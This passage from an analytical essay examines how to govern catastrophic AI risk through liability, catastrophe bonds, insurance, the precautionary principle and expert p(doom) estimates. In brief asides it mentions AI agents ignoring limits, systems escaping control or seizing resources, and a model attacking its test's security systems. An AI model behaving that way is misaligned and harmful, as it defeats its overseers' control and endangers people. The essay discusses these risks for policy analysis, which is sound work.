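The developer can also reduce this bill without making a catastrophe less likely. It might add a filter that blocks half of such break-ins but does nothing about the agent's tendency to ignore limits. The chance of a lawsuit then falls to 1 in 200 and the expected bill to $50 million. A court that knew this could double the award to $20 billion, but judges don't see the break-ins the filter blocked. The developer could also settle quietly with its victims. Laws that require developers to report serious incidents would make settlements harder to hide. Courts could also reserve the largest awards for harms that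 a developer could have prevented only by reducing the risk of a catastrophe as well.

Trout adds that such harms may be hard to find, that courts would improvise the probabilities, and that a developer might think it safer to invest in lawyers than in safeguards. He also warns that the awards may be unconstitutional. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. The award in the example is 2,000 times the compensation. Limiting it to nine times would reduce it to $45 million and the expected bill from $100 million to $450,000.

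The judgment-proof problem also comes up again, because an award of $10 billion would take everything the developer in the first example owns. Compulsory insurance could help, but some American states do not allow insurers to cover punitive damages.

### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond sets money aside for a disaster before it happens. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, and Reti and Weil propose a version for AI in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026). A developer would set up a separate company to sell the bonds to hedge funds and other professional investors. That company would hold the proceeds in safe assets while the developer paid the investors a yearly coupon. If a defined catastrophe happened, some or all of the money would go towards paying for the damage, and the investors would lose it. Otherwise they would get it back when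 the bond matured.

A catastrophe bond's contract has to define what triggers payment. If the trigger is a court judgment against the developer, victims may wait years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources by itself, would release the money sooner, but it might happen without hurting anyone, or fail to happen in a real disaster. A third possible trigger is total AI losses across the industry, which avoids arguments about whose model was to blame but makes one developer's carelessness costly to the others. Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers, so that a technical event moves the money into escrow and a court has to confirm liability before anyone receives it.

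No loss record exists from which to set the coupon, so Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% of the money per year. They add four to six times as much for uncertainty:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If five developers paid $10 million a year each, these rates would support bonds worth about $350 million to $500 million. With an expected loss of 0.2%, the same payments would support $3.6 billion to $5 billion. Investors would set the actual price through the coupon they accepted, but they too would have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base their estimates. Reti and Weil suggest that a lack of buyers would be a sign of greater danger than developers or regulators had assumed. It might equally mean that investors did not want a bond likely to fail at the same time as their technology shares collapsed.

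A developer that has sold its risk to investors has less reason to reduce it. Reti and Weil would therefore raise or lower the coupon according to an independent index of each developer's safety practices. Whoever compiled the index would do the work of an insurance inspector.

### Insurers as regulators

In *Insurance as Governance* (2003), Richard Ericson, Aaron Doyle and Dean Barry described private insurers as governing alongside the state, through contracts, inspections and surveillance. Essays in Baker and Simon's collection also treat insurance as a means of regulating conduct. American fire insurers, for example, founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and local governments have since turned its model codes into law. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), Shauhin Talesh has more recently studied how cyber insurers turn disputed risks into standards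 that customers must meet.

Insurers pay for their customers' liability, which does not always match the harm those customers cause. Trout's 2025 article cites another study by Talesh, in which companies insuring employers against discrimination claims mostly taught them how to avoid lawsuits rather than how to treat their staff better. Under strict liability, an insurer gains less from hiding evidence of fault, because the customer is liable with or without it.

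Nuclear insurers have done better. Engineers from American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the first layer of cover, inspect each plant and can add a surcharge to its premium. These surcharges correlate with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reports. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that covers damage to the plants themselves, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that does its own inspections. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job.

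Trout also credits the insurers with accurate pricing. One can infer an accident rate from a premium. In 2025, $500 million of cover for a single-reactor site cost about $1.1 million a year on average. At that price, ignoring the insurers' expenses, they would break even if a site used up its cover once in about 455 years. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage once in 400 reactor-years, whereas a government report had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 study of past accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

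This evidence is weaker than it looks. The crude worldwide rate of famous meltdowns, 1 in 6,700 reactor-years, is closer to the government's estimate than to the insurers', although counting lesser core damage would move it towards the insurers'. Insurers also charge extra when they are unsure, so a high premium may reflect caution more than knowledge.

It is also unclear how much safety the insurers added. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power plants* (Gudgel, 2023) describes a partnership between the federal government, insurers and power companies, so any of them may be responsible for a plant's good safety record. Insurers had been covering reactors for two decades before Three Mile Island, and the industry created its institute only after that accident.

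The pool also has three advantages over AI insurers. It has no competitors for its liability cover, its customers must buy it, and reactors change far less from year to year than AI models do. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company requires its customers to obtain a safety certificate backed by quarterly outside tests, according to CSIS, but these customers mostly need cover for everyday failures of AI agents. The nuclear record therefore gives some reason to expect useful inspections from the kind of insurer Trout proposes, a specialist with a monopoly and compulsory customers, but little reason to expect them from today's market.

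Even a good inspector looks mainly for dangers that someone has foreseen. Trout's own survey of the record shows that life insurers, who had planned for pandemics, came through Covid-19 fairly well, while business interruption insurers took heavy losses because they had not foreseen long lockdowns.

### Losses outside every scheme

None of these funds is large enough for the worst losses. The largest proposed industry pool is in the tens of billions of dollars, and a government that promised to pay the rest of a multi-trillion-dollar loss would have to raise taxes or borrow in a damaged economy. International arrangements are smaller still. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes a European nuclear treaty, the Paris Convention, under which private, national and international cover together provide at least €1.5 billion. The paper also predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident",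 which would be harder to settle if the victims and the developer were in different countries.

Liability works badly when nobody can trace a harm to a particular company, or when the harm emerges so slowly that the company has already closed. Trout also writes that "insurers will never replace the police," and liability does little to stop deliberate attacks, since someone who uses a model to build a weapon is unlikely to worry about being sued.

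Compensation is useless after human extinction or a permanent loss of control, so only a charge made beforehand could help. Trout's fee and Weil's punitive damages both qualify, because a developer could owe either before such a catastrophe happened. Both depend on an estimate of how likely the catastrophe is. If the true chance in the earlier example were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the right fee would be $10 billion, and a developer that had paid $100 million would have covered 1% of the risk it imposed on others.

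## Precaution

Precaution means acting against a serious or irreversible harm before anyone can establish its probability. A government that cannot estimate how likely a catastrophe is, and so cannot set a fee for it, can still ban, delay or restrict the activity that might cause it. Ewald (2002), in *The return of Descartes's malicious demon*, presents precaution as part of a new way of dealing with insecurity, following earlier ones based on individual fault and social insurance. He makes the same argument in a Spanish essay, *Filosofía de la Precaución*.

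### Responsibility, solidarity and safety

Ewald divides the period since the French Civil Code of 1804 into three regimes, which a village downstream of a dye works can illustrate.

Under *responsibility*, the nineteenth-century regime, a villager who falls ill bears the cost himself unless he can prove that the owner was at fault. Responsibility then meant that people could not pass their misfortunes on to others. The villager should have had the foresight to save or buy insurance, but the state could not compel him to, because foresight was no longer a virtue if it was forced.

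Under *solidarity*, which spread after the accident law of 1898, a fund pays the villager whoever was at fault. Inspectors also measure the dye in the river and set a limit. Ewald traces this kind of prevention partly to Louis Pasteur's work on contagion. Once people knew that their health depended on their neighbours' behaviour, governments had a reason to make hygiene compulsory.

Ewald found no settled name for the third regime and provisionally called it *safety*, in the strict sense used in the nuclear industry. Suppose a few researchers suspect that the dye will permanently destroy life in the river, but cannot prove it. The government has to decide, before the scientists agree, whether to close the works. Ewald thinks such problems became prominent in the 1980s through infected transfusions, global environmental threats, and products whose defects nobody could have detected when they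 were sold.

Ewald calls the three regimes complementary attitudes to uncertainty, all of which existed long before they took their modern legal forms. One does not replace another, so the villagers may need savings, a compensation fund and a ban on the dye at the same time.

### Prevention and precaution

Prevention reduces the probability of a harm whose causes and frequency are known. Suppose one unit of donated blood in 10,000 carries a certain virus, and a test costs £2 per unit. Finding each infected unit then costs £20,000, which a blood service can compare with the cost of treating a patient who catches the virus.

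Precaution begins when the blood service only suspects that a virus exists. Ewald asks whether doctors should keep giving transfusions if the blood might contain a new type of hepatitis whose severity they cannot judge. If between one unit in 1,000 and one in a million carried it, finding each infected unit would cost between £2,000 and £2 million. The service would not know what benefit it was paying for, because the virus might be harmless.

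Laws on precaution generally apply only when the possible harm is serious or irreversible. A French environmental law of February 1995 required officials not to let scientific uncertainty delay effective and proportionate measures against such harm, provided the cost was economically acceptable. Ewald expected the precautionary principle to spread beyond environmental policy. He notes that any death is irreversible for the person who dies, but thinks the principle mainly concerns catastrophic collective harms.

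### The malicious demon

Under solidarity, Ewald argues, a society could accept a dangerous activity as long as somebody paid for the damage. This arrangement fails if the damage is irreversible and has no price, so the only rational policy is to prevent such damage. Ewald adds that many victims now refuse this arrangement even when the compensation is generous, and find peace only when a court convicts the people responsible.

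The decision-maker must therefore imagine the worst. In his *Meditations*, Descartes supposed that a malicious demon was deceiving him, to find out which of his beliefs survived the doubt. Ewald's decision-maker supposes that the demon has hidden a catastrophe in an innocent-looking project. Ewald finds the basis for this in the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued that people may gamble with their own lives but not with the survival of humanity.

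Descartes found that he could not doubt his own existence, but a minister's doubts have no such natural stopping point, because somebody can imagine a disaster following from almost any project. The French law sets a limit by restricting the cost of precautions, but Ewald sees at least an apparent contradiction in asking officials to consider harms beyond price and then to spend only an acceptable amount on avoiding them.

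Finally, he argues that precaution changes how courts assign blame. Under the older law, a manufacturer who could not have known of a danger was innocent. Under precaution, ignorance is a reason for more care, and a court may judge the manufacturer by what he should have suspected. Since no established rule told him what to do, the court would have to examine how he decided, such as whether he investigated early warnings. Harm may also appear decades later, after the usual time limit for a claim has passed.

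Negligence law already holds people to what a reasonable person would have foreseen. Holding them to what they should have suspected is a change of degree, but it could be a large one, because people can suspect far more dangers than they can foresee. Ewald himself fears that punishing people for failing to suspect a danger would severely discourage enterprise.

Political leaders also lose an excuse when experts disagree. A minister can no longer say that she followed their advice, so she has to take the decision as her own, however much science she has read.

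### Contaminated blood

In the mid-1980s, French haemophiliacs caught HIV from clotting products that manufacturers could have made safe by heating. Ewald regrets that the people in charge relied on scientific certainty alone. He also says the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, used the precautionary principle to extend the state's liability.

The court's ruling of April 1993 supports him less than he suggests. According to the ruling, scientists had considered transmission of the virus by transfusion established since November 1983, and had recognised since October 1984 that heating inactivated the virus. A health ministry epidemiologist warned officials unequivocally on 22 November 1984. The court held the state liable for infections from that day until 20 October 1985. The danger and its remedy were both known during those eleven months, so the officials' failure was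 one of prevention.

Precaution would have mattered earlier, when doctors only suspected that blood could carry the disease. A court that applied Ewald's standard strictly might have dated the state's liability from 1983 or even 1982, and more victims could then have claimed.

The case better supports Ewald's account of victims. Parliament created a compensation fund in December 1991, but victims still wanted criminal trials, and in 1992 a court sentenced the former head of the national transfusion centre to four years in prison. The fund also shows that compensation kept a role, as Ewald expected, even though nobody could undo the infections. He thought insurers would limit how much they paid and for how long, and suggested modelling compensation on France's 1982 scheme for natural disasters, in which the state guarantees payment if necessary.

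### Detention without trial

Aradau and van Munster apply Ewald's two conditions, scientific uncertainty and irreversible damage, to the war on terror. They describe precaution as another form of government through risk, which officials add to the older ones, whereas Beck had thought such dangers showed the limits of control. The features of precaution are zero tolerance of risk, reasoning from the worst case, a shifted burden of proof, and a concern with serious and irreversible damage.

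Officials combine old and new techniques in surveillance. The police had long used profiles to select suspicious groups. An official report on the London bombings of July 2005 found that nothing had marked out the four attackers. If attackers look like anyone else, the police cannot find them with a profile. Aradau and van Munster argue that governments then extend surveillance to everybody, through identity cards and biometric checks, while continuing to use profiles.

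Aradau and van Munster's clearest case is Belmarsh, a high-security prison in London. Under a 2001 Act, the British government could detain foreign terrorist suspects indefinitely without trial if it could not deport them. Aradau and van Munster write that it hardly mattered whether the evidence was a pair of boots donated to Chechen rebels or something more substantial. The detainees had to show that they were harmless, which was as hard for them as it was for the asylum patients whom psychiatrists called dangerous.

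This describes the reasoning behind detention well, but the practice at Belmarsh was less extreme. Detainees could not see some of the evidence against them, but they could appeal to a special commission, and one man won his release in 2004. The government also did not pursue zero risk consistently. The Act did not apply to British suspects, and it let foreign detainees go free if they left for another country, where they could have continued planning attacks. The House of Lords relied on such inconsistencies when it ruled in December 2004 that the detentions were disproportionate and discriminatory. The following year, Parliament replaced them with control orders, which could restrict both British and foreign suspects.

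The judges in the Belmarsh case did not accept that an imagined catastrophe was enough to justify detention. Aradau and van Munster write that precaution moves decisions from the courts to administrators, but in this case the courts took back some of that power.

Ewald and his readers differ less than their vocabulary suggests. He separates calculable risk from the uncertainty that calls for precaution, whereas Aradau and van Munster speak of "precautionary risk". Baker (2002), in *Liability and Insurance After September 11th*, interprets Ewald as announcing a shift to zero risk. But in his Spanish essay, Ewald uses "zero risk" to mean a risk that has no price, and to raise the question of what would be worth running a risk for.

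### Does precaution forbid everything?

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the precautionary principle. In its strongest forms, the principle requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that these forms lead "in no direction at all", because regulation creates risks too. For example, they forbid a health minister to continue transfusions that may spread a suspected virus, but also forbid her to stop them, because patients will bleed to death.

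*The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (Sunstein, 2005) extends the objection to homeland security and war. *Precautionary Logic and a Policy of Moderation* (Arnoldussen) counts the American case for invading Iraq in 2003 as precautionary, including Condoleezza Rice's warning about waiting until the smoking gun became a mushroom cloud. The invaders found no stockpiles of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and the war killed more than 100,000 people. Anyone who had imagined the worst about the invasion could have used the same principle to oppose it.

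Sunstein criticizes the strong version of the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration is weaker, stating only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A statement from a 1998 conference at Wingspread goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Assigning the burden this way does not solve the minister's problem, because both giving transfusions and banning them could count as the activity.

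Philosophers have tried to make the principle precise, with conflicting results. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes an example by Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and scientists disagree about whether iron acetate would save it. The chemical would also harm animals that drink the water. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the outcomes are:

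| | The acetate would save the lake | The lake would recover anyway | The lake would die anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

One rule, maximin, is to choose the option with the best worst case. The worst case is −17 for adding the acetate and −12 for doing nothing, so maximin favors doing nothing. Another rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option with the smallest maximum shortfall relative to the alternative. Adding the acetate could turn out up to 5 worse than doing nothing, and doing nothing could turn out up to 7 worse than adding it, so this rule favors adding it. Each rule has defenders who consider it precautionary.

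If the scientists could assign probabilities, this would be a case of prevention, and adding the acetate would have the better expected result whenever its chance of saving the lake was above 5/12, or about 42%. Without probabilities, the choice depends on which rule the decision-maker prefers.

Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts maximin to cases that meet four conditions. Probabilities must be unknown or very unreliable, and the threats must be realistic. The options the rule rejects must have unacceptable outcomes, and people must care little about gains beyond the minimum the rule guarantees. David Resnik's version requires only "reasonable measures" against plausible and serious threats. A measure should be effective, affordable and proportionate to the threat, so a regulator has to consider the measure's own effects. Godard and Lagadec (2003) similarly contrast an "apocalyptic" approach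 to precaution with a "proportional" one.

These versions avoid the objection that precaution forbids everything, but they work best when one option is clearly safer. Heating blood products cost money and wasted some of the clotting factor. Even if the suspicion about HIV had been wrong, the worst result of heating would have been tolerable, so officials could have chosen it without knowing the probability of infection. In the Iraq decision, war and inaction both had catastrophic worst cases, so a government had to judge which worst case was more likely, and by how much. A proportionate principle is then hard to distinguish from weighing costs and benefits, as Sunstein recommends, except that it lets officials act on a plausible threat without claiming a precision they do not have.

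OpenAI's decision to treat ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology, as a precaution, resembles heating the blood. If the model was less capable than OpenAI suspected, the extra safeguards would cost the company some money and inconvenience its customers. Pausing the development of frontier models is a harder case if Anthropic is right that a pause could leave less careful companies in the lead, because both pausing and continuing might then end in catastrophe.

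## Probability estimates of AI catastrophe

A government choosing between pausing AI development and continuing it has to judge which is more likely to end in catastrophe. Many researchers now offer estimates of "p(doom)", which usually means the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

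The two remarks are consistent if the 10% is a degree of belief and not a rate, since Hinton has no earlier catastrophes to count. Betting can give such a number a meaning. For example, someone who gives a horse a 10% chance should think £10 a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if it wins. This method does not work for human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect on the bet.

An estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe means little without a defined event and a deadline. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several estimates from September 2026. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation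 or coordinated slowdown. If the risk were the same every year, 10% in a decade would be about 1% a year, and 70% in three years would be about 33% a year. Irving's estimate can't be converted to an annual risk because it has no deadline.

### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI journals and conferences. About 15% of those invited took part. Some were asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers.

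Other respondents saw different wordings. The median stayed at 5% when the question added a deadline of 100 years, but it was 10% when the question was about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all the ways combined. Each respondent saw only one version, so the inconsistency is between the group medians, not within any one person's answers.

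Grace and colleagues also describe a related study in which college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower when they saw the odds of some unlikely events beforehand. A millionfold reduction would turn an estimate of 5% into 1 in 20 million. AI researchers are more used to probabilities and may be harder to sway, but nobody has shown how much harder.

AI Impacts, which runs these surveys, questioned researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. The median had doubled, while the mean had risen by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median could have doubled because a fairly small group moved from 5% to 10%.

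Only about 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 replied. Across the three wordings, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, but those respondents make up only about 4% of everyone invited. The rest may hold similar views, but their answers are unknown. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism of AI Impacts' links to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. AI Impacts argues in an *FAQ* (2025) that people underrate its methods because of misunderstandings. The low response rate is a more serious problem than the group's links, because it could bias the result in either direction.

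Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard answered a slightly adapted version of the 2023 question. Their median answer was between 40% and 60%, even before they heard the speakers.

AI models' estimates agree much more closely than people's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to the 2023 question. The median was 10%, and nine in ten estimates were between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the human answers had ranged from 0% to 100%. This agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right, because developers train their models on much of the same text, some of which probably discusses the surveys.

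### Tournaments and panels

A survey takes a respondent a few minutes, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants worked through four stages, with rewards for accuracy and for written reasons that helped others forecast better.

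The median superforecaster put the probability of human extinction caused by AI before 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others.

By 2025, the organisers could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had put the chance of an AI system performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 at 2.3%, and experts had put it at 8.6%. If faster progress makes catastrophe more likely, this gives some reason to think the 0.38% estimate is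 too low. But participants who did better on the short-term questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of extinction, so their results do not show which extinction estimates to trust.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. In May and June 2026 it asked them about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their answers separately for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030.

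Researchers at MIT used a third method, the Delphi study, for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a Delphi study, experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. The 272 participants considered 24 kinds of AI risk over five years.

| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |
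| AI researchers, 2024 (Portfolio) | The same | None | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Expert panel, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or similar harm | Five years | At least 10% for each of 18 kinds of risk |

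The last row uses the loosest definition of catastrophe, although it looks the most alarming. The Fukushima accident, which cost about $190 billion, would have met that definition. A politician who reads "10% chance of catastrophe" therefore needs to find out whether the forecasters meant an expensive accident or human extinction.

### Opinions counted like deaths

Extinction by AI has none of the three features of risk in Ewald's sense. Its probability is not calculable, because there are no earlier cases to count. The statistics in the surveys describe what researchers believe, and surveying more researchers would measure those beliefs more precisely without adding any observed catastrophes. Nobody could pool the loss or compensate for it, since extinction would leave no one to pay or to claim.

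The 2026 panel also estimated the probability of smaller harms. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by 2050. If accidents that kill 50 people become common enough to count, insurers may be able to set premiums for them, which would make them risks in Ewald's sense. Some other events the panel considered can never become risks in this sense.

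O'Malley's concept of government through uncertainty fits the estimates much better, since the forecasters rely on judgment and foresight. The written reasons in the 2022 tournament included imagined sequences of events. In one, an AI system accidentally wipes out humanity by lowering the Earth's temperature, because computers run faster in the cold. A court judging negligence also imagines consequences, but it decides only whether a reasonable person would have foreseen them. Forecasters add a percentage, which can make their foresight look like a measurement.

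### From a post on X to a hearing

People can use an estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe to rank dangers, justify spending or rules, and get others to listen, whether or not the estimate is accurate. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, invited arguments about this probability in a contest for essays on the future of AI and its dangers. It presumably thought its grants should depend on the answer.

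The Delphi study was less useful for ranking dangers. With 18 of 24 risks above 10%, it gives officials little help in deciding where to begin. When the experts had to name their top three concerns, no more than 27% chose any one risk, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

A high estimate does not determine policy either. In the 2024 survey, 34% of researchers wanted AI progress to be slower over the next five years, and 34% wanted it to be faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The surveys asked different questions, so their results do not show that researchers changed their minds.

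Hubinger's probability estimate spread well beyond his original post. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger agreed with him on X and put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade. The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction* reported both warnings, along with calls for action from Democrats and Republicans. A summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed the period to "this decade", making it about six years shorter.

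At a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, Speaker Julie Menin asked AI companies to quantify the risk in the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that she didn't know, and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "None of these levels is remotely acceptable" (Dugan, *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*).

The questioning had come to include numbers, but Dwyer's answer made the difference between 1% and 20% irrelevant, because both led to the same conclusion. A company that took this view would have to stop, show that the risk was below 1%, or argue that stopping would be more dangerous.

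The political response is hard to attribute to Hubinger's 10% estimate, because lawmakers were also reacting to Coxon's resignation and the attack on Hugging Face. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* quotes a policy adviser who thought most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. The same article reports little sign that Congress would pass a law, and President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction. The estimate probably helped to attract attention, but there is no good evidence that it led to a rule.

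The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a policy document, also cites the survey by Grace and colleagues. The citation shows awareness of the survey, but an official's decision based on it would be better evidence of influence.

People who estimate the probability of AI catastrophe often have public standing before they give a number. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senator Sanders invited Hinton to brief senators on AI dangers in September, and Hinton was famous long before he gave his estimate of 10%. The 241 AI models gave the same figure but did not have his standing. Superforecasters are different, because few politicians would have a reason to listen to them without their predictions.

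Stories about AI's future may influence politicians even without a probability estimate. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare three such accounts, using one text for each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns of extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen promises abundance, and the Distributed AI Research Institute emphasises present injustices. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three accounts treat the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the proposed remedy, and that such narratives narrow the choices governments consider.

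They find similar assumptions in actual policies, such as President Biden's 2023 order, which used computing power as a sign of danger. But they admit they do not know how the ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviews to find out. Their text on extinction dates from 2025, so it cannot have influenced Biden's order, though its ideas are older. The resemblance is a good reason for the interviews, but it does not establish that the narratives shaped the policies.

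### Are the estimates too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore these probabilities. They made the case in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. They begin with the three ways a forecaster might justify a number to a sceptic:

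1. By induction from similar events, as a car insurer uses past accidents. AI extinction has no similar events, and the extinction of animal species reveals little about whether people will lose control of AI.
2. By deduction from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a giant asteroid impact from thousands of small ones, because the size and frequency of impacts are related. Nobody has such a theory for AI.
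3. By personal judgment. Forecasters then ask others to trust them because of their record on other questions.

They argue that the third justification fails because a good record of forecasting elections is little evidence of skill at forecasting extinction, and because nobody can detect a habit of exaggerating tiny risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same except that he gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If they forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell from a standard score that the first is better.

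This overstates the difficulty. If both forecasters predict the same events, chance affects their scores in much the same way, and by a rough calculation the number needed falls to about 100,000. If every event has a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. An organiser could test forecasters on unlikely events such as rare industrial accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection would remain, since skill at predicting industrial accidents may not carry over to AI.

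They also argue on political grounds that a democratic government should be able to justify restrictions to those affected, such as companies that want to release their models openly. It cannot do so by citing a forecaster's hunch. Multiplying the hunch by an enormous loss makes the problem worse, because a 1% chance of killing eight billion people gives 80 million expected deaths, which could seem to justify almost any restriction.

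Defenders of forecasting reply that officials make such judgments whether or not they state a number. A government that spends nothing on a danger is acting as if the danger, or the benefit of spending, were close to zero. If it never states that judgment, nobody can ask for its reasons or check later whether it was wrong. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that stating probabilities makes people accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress accurately.

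Words can also hide disagreement. The AI researcher Paul Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). One senator may take this to mean 1% and another 30%, without either noticing that they disagree. Numbers have a similar problem, since people disagree about what counts as high. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her estimate was only 15%. But because she gave a number, Narayanan and Kapoor could object that it was about a thousand times too high for an optimist.

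They are right that a survey median cannot justify a costly restriction by itself, but their own recommendation also needs some estimate. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, and a reader commented on the essay that people as uncertain as they are could not know this. They also want policies that help across a range of possible risks, which requires estimating how wide that range is.

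A range can be enough for a decision. Suppose a safety measure would cut the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. If *p* is the chance without the measure, it is worth its cost when

*p* × 0.1 × $10 trillion > cost

A measure costing $1 billion passes if *p* is above 0.1%, so people who put *p* at 0.38% and people who put it at 3% can both support it. A measure costing $10 billion passes only if *p* is above 1%, so the two groups will disagree about it. Officials therefore need a better estimate of *p* to decide on the second measure, but not the first.

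This calculation also requires an estimate of the measure's effect, which most estimates of p(doom) leave out. The 2026 panel put the risk by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, but those scenarios differ in how capable AI becomes. The panel did not estimate what would happen if a particular law slowed progress. For example, a careless company in another country might then take the lead.

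### Step-by-step models and numerical limits

Some researchers break an AI catastrophe into separate steps, much as engineers do with a reactor meltdown. A simple model has three steps: someone builds a sufficiently capable system (A), it escapes control (B), and nobody stops it before it causes a catastrophe (C). Then

P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in the Future Fund's contest, used a model of this kind and reached a best estimate of about 1.6%. Bates argues that a single average is misleading when people are very unsure of each step. Suppose each of the three probabilities is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average for each step is 50%, so the average risk is 12.5%. Yet the risk is below 1% in half of the eight possible combinations, and it is as high as 73% in only one.

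Knowing that most combinations are fairly safe can be useful, because it shows that research identifying the right one would be valuable. Until that research is done, a government deciding whether to act should use the average of 12.5%, since the dangerous case might be the real one. For the same reason, an official who thought every respondent in the 2023 survey equally likely to be right should have used their mean of 16.2% rather than the median of 5%.

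A step-by-step model also shows where people disagree. Two researchers who put the risk at 1% and 20% may agree about when capable systems will arrive and differ only on whether anyone could stop one. Experiments can partly inform some steps. OpenAI could count how often GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the security systems around it in a test, but it has no similar way to count how often humanity would recover from losing control. The final estimate will be no more reliable than the least reliable step.

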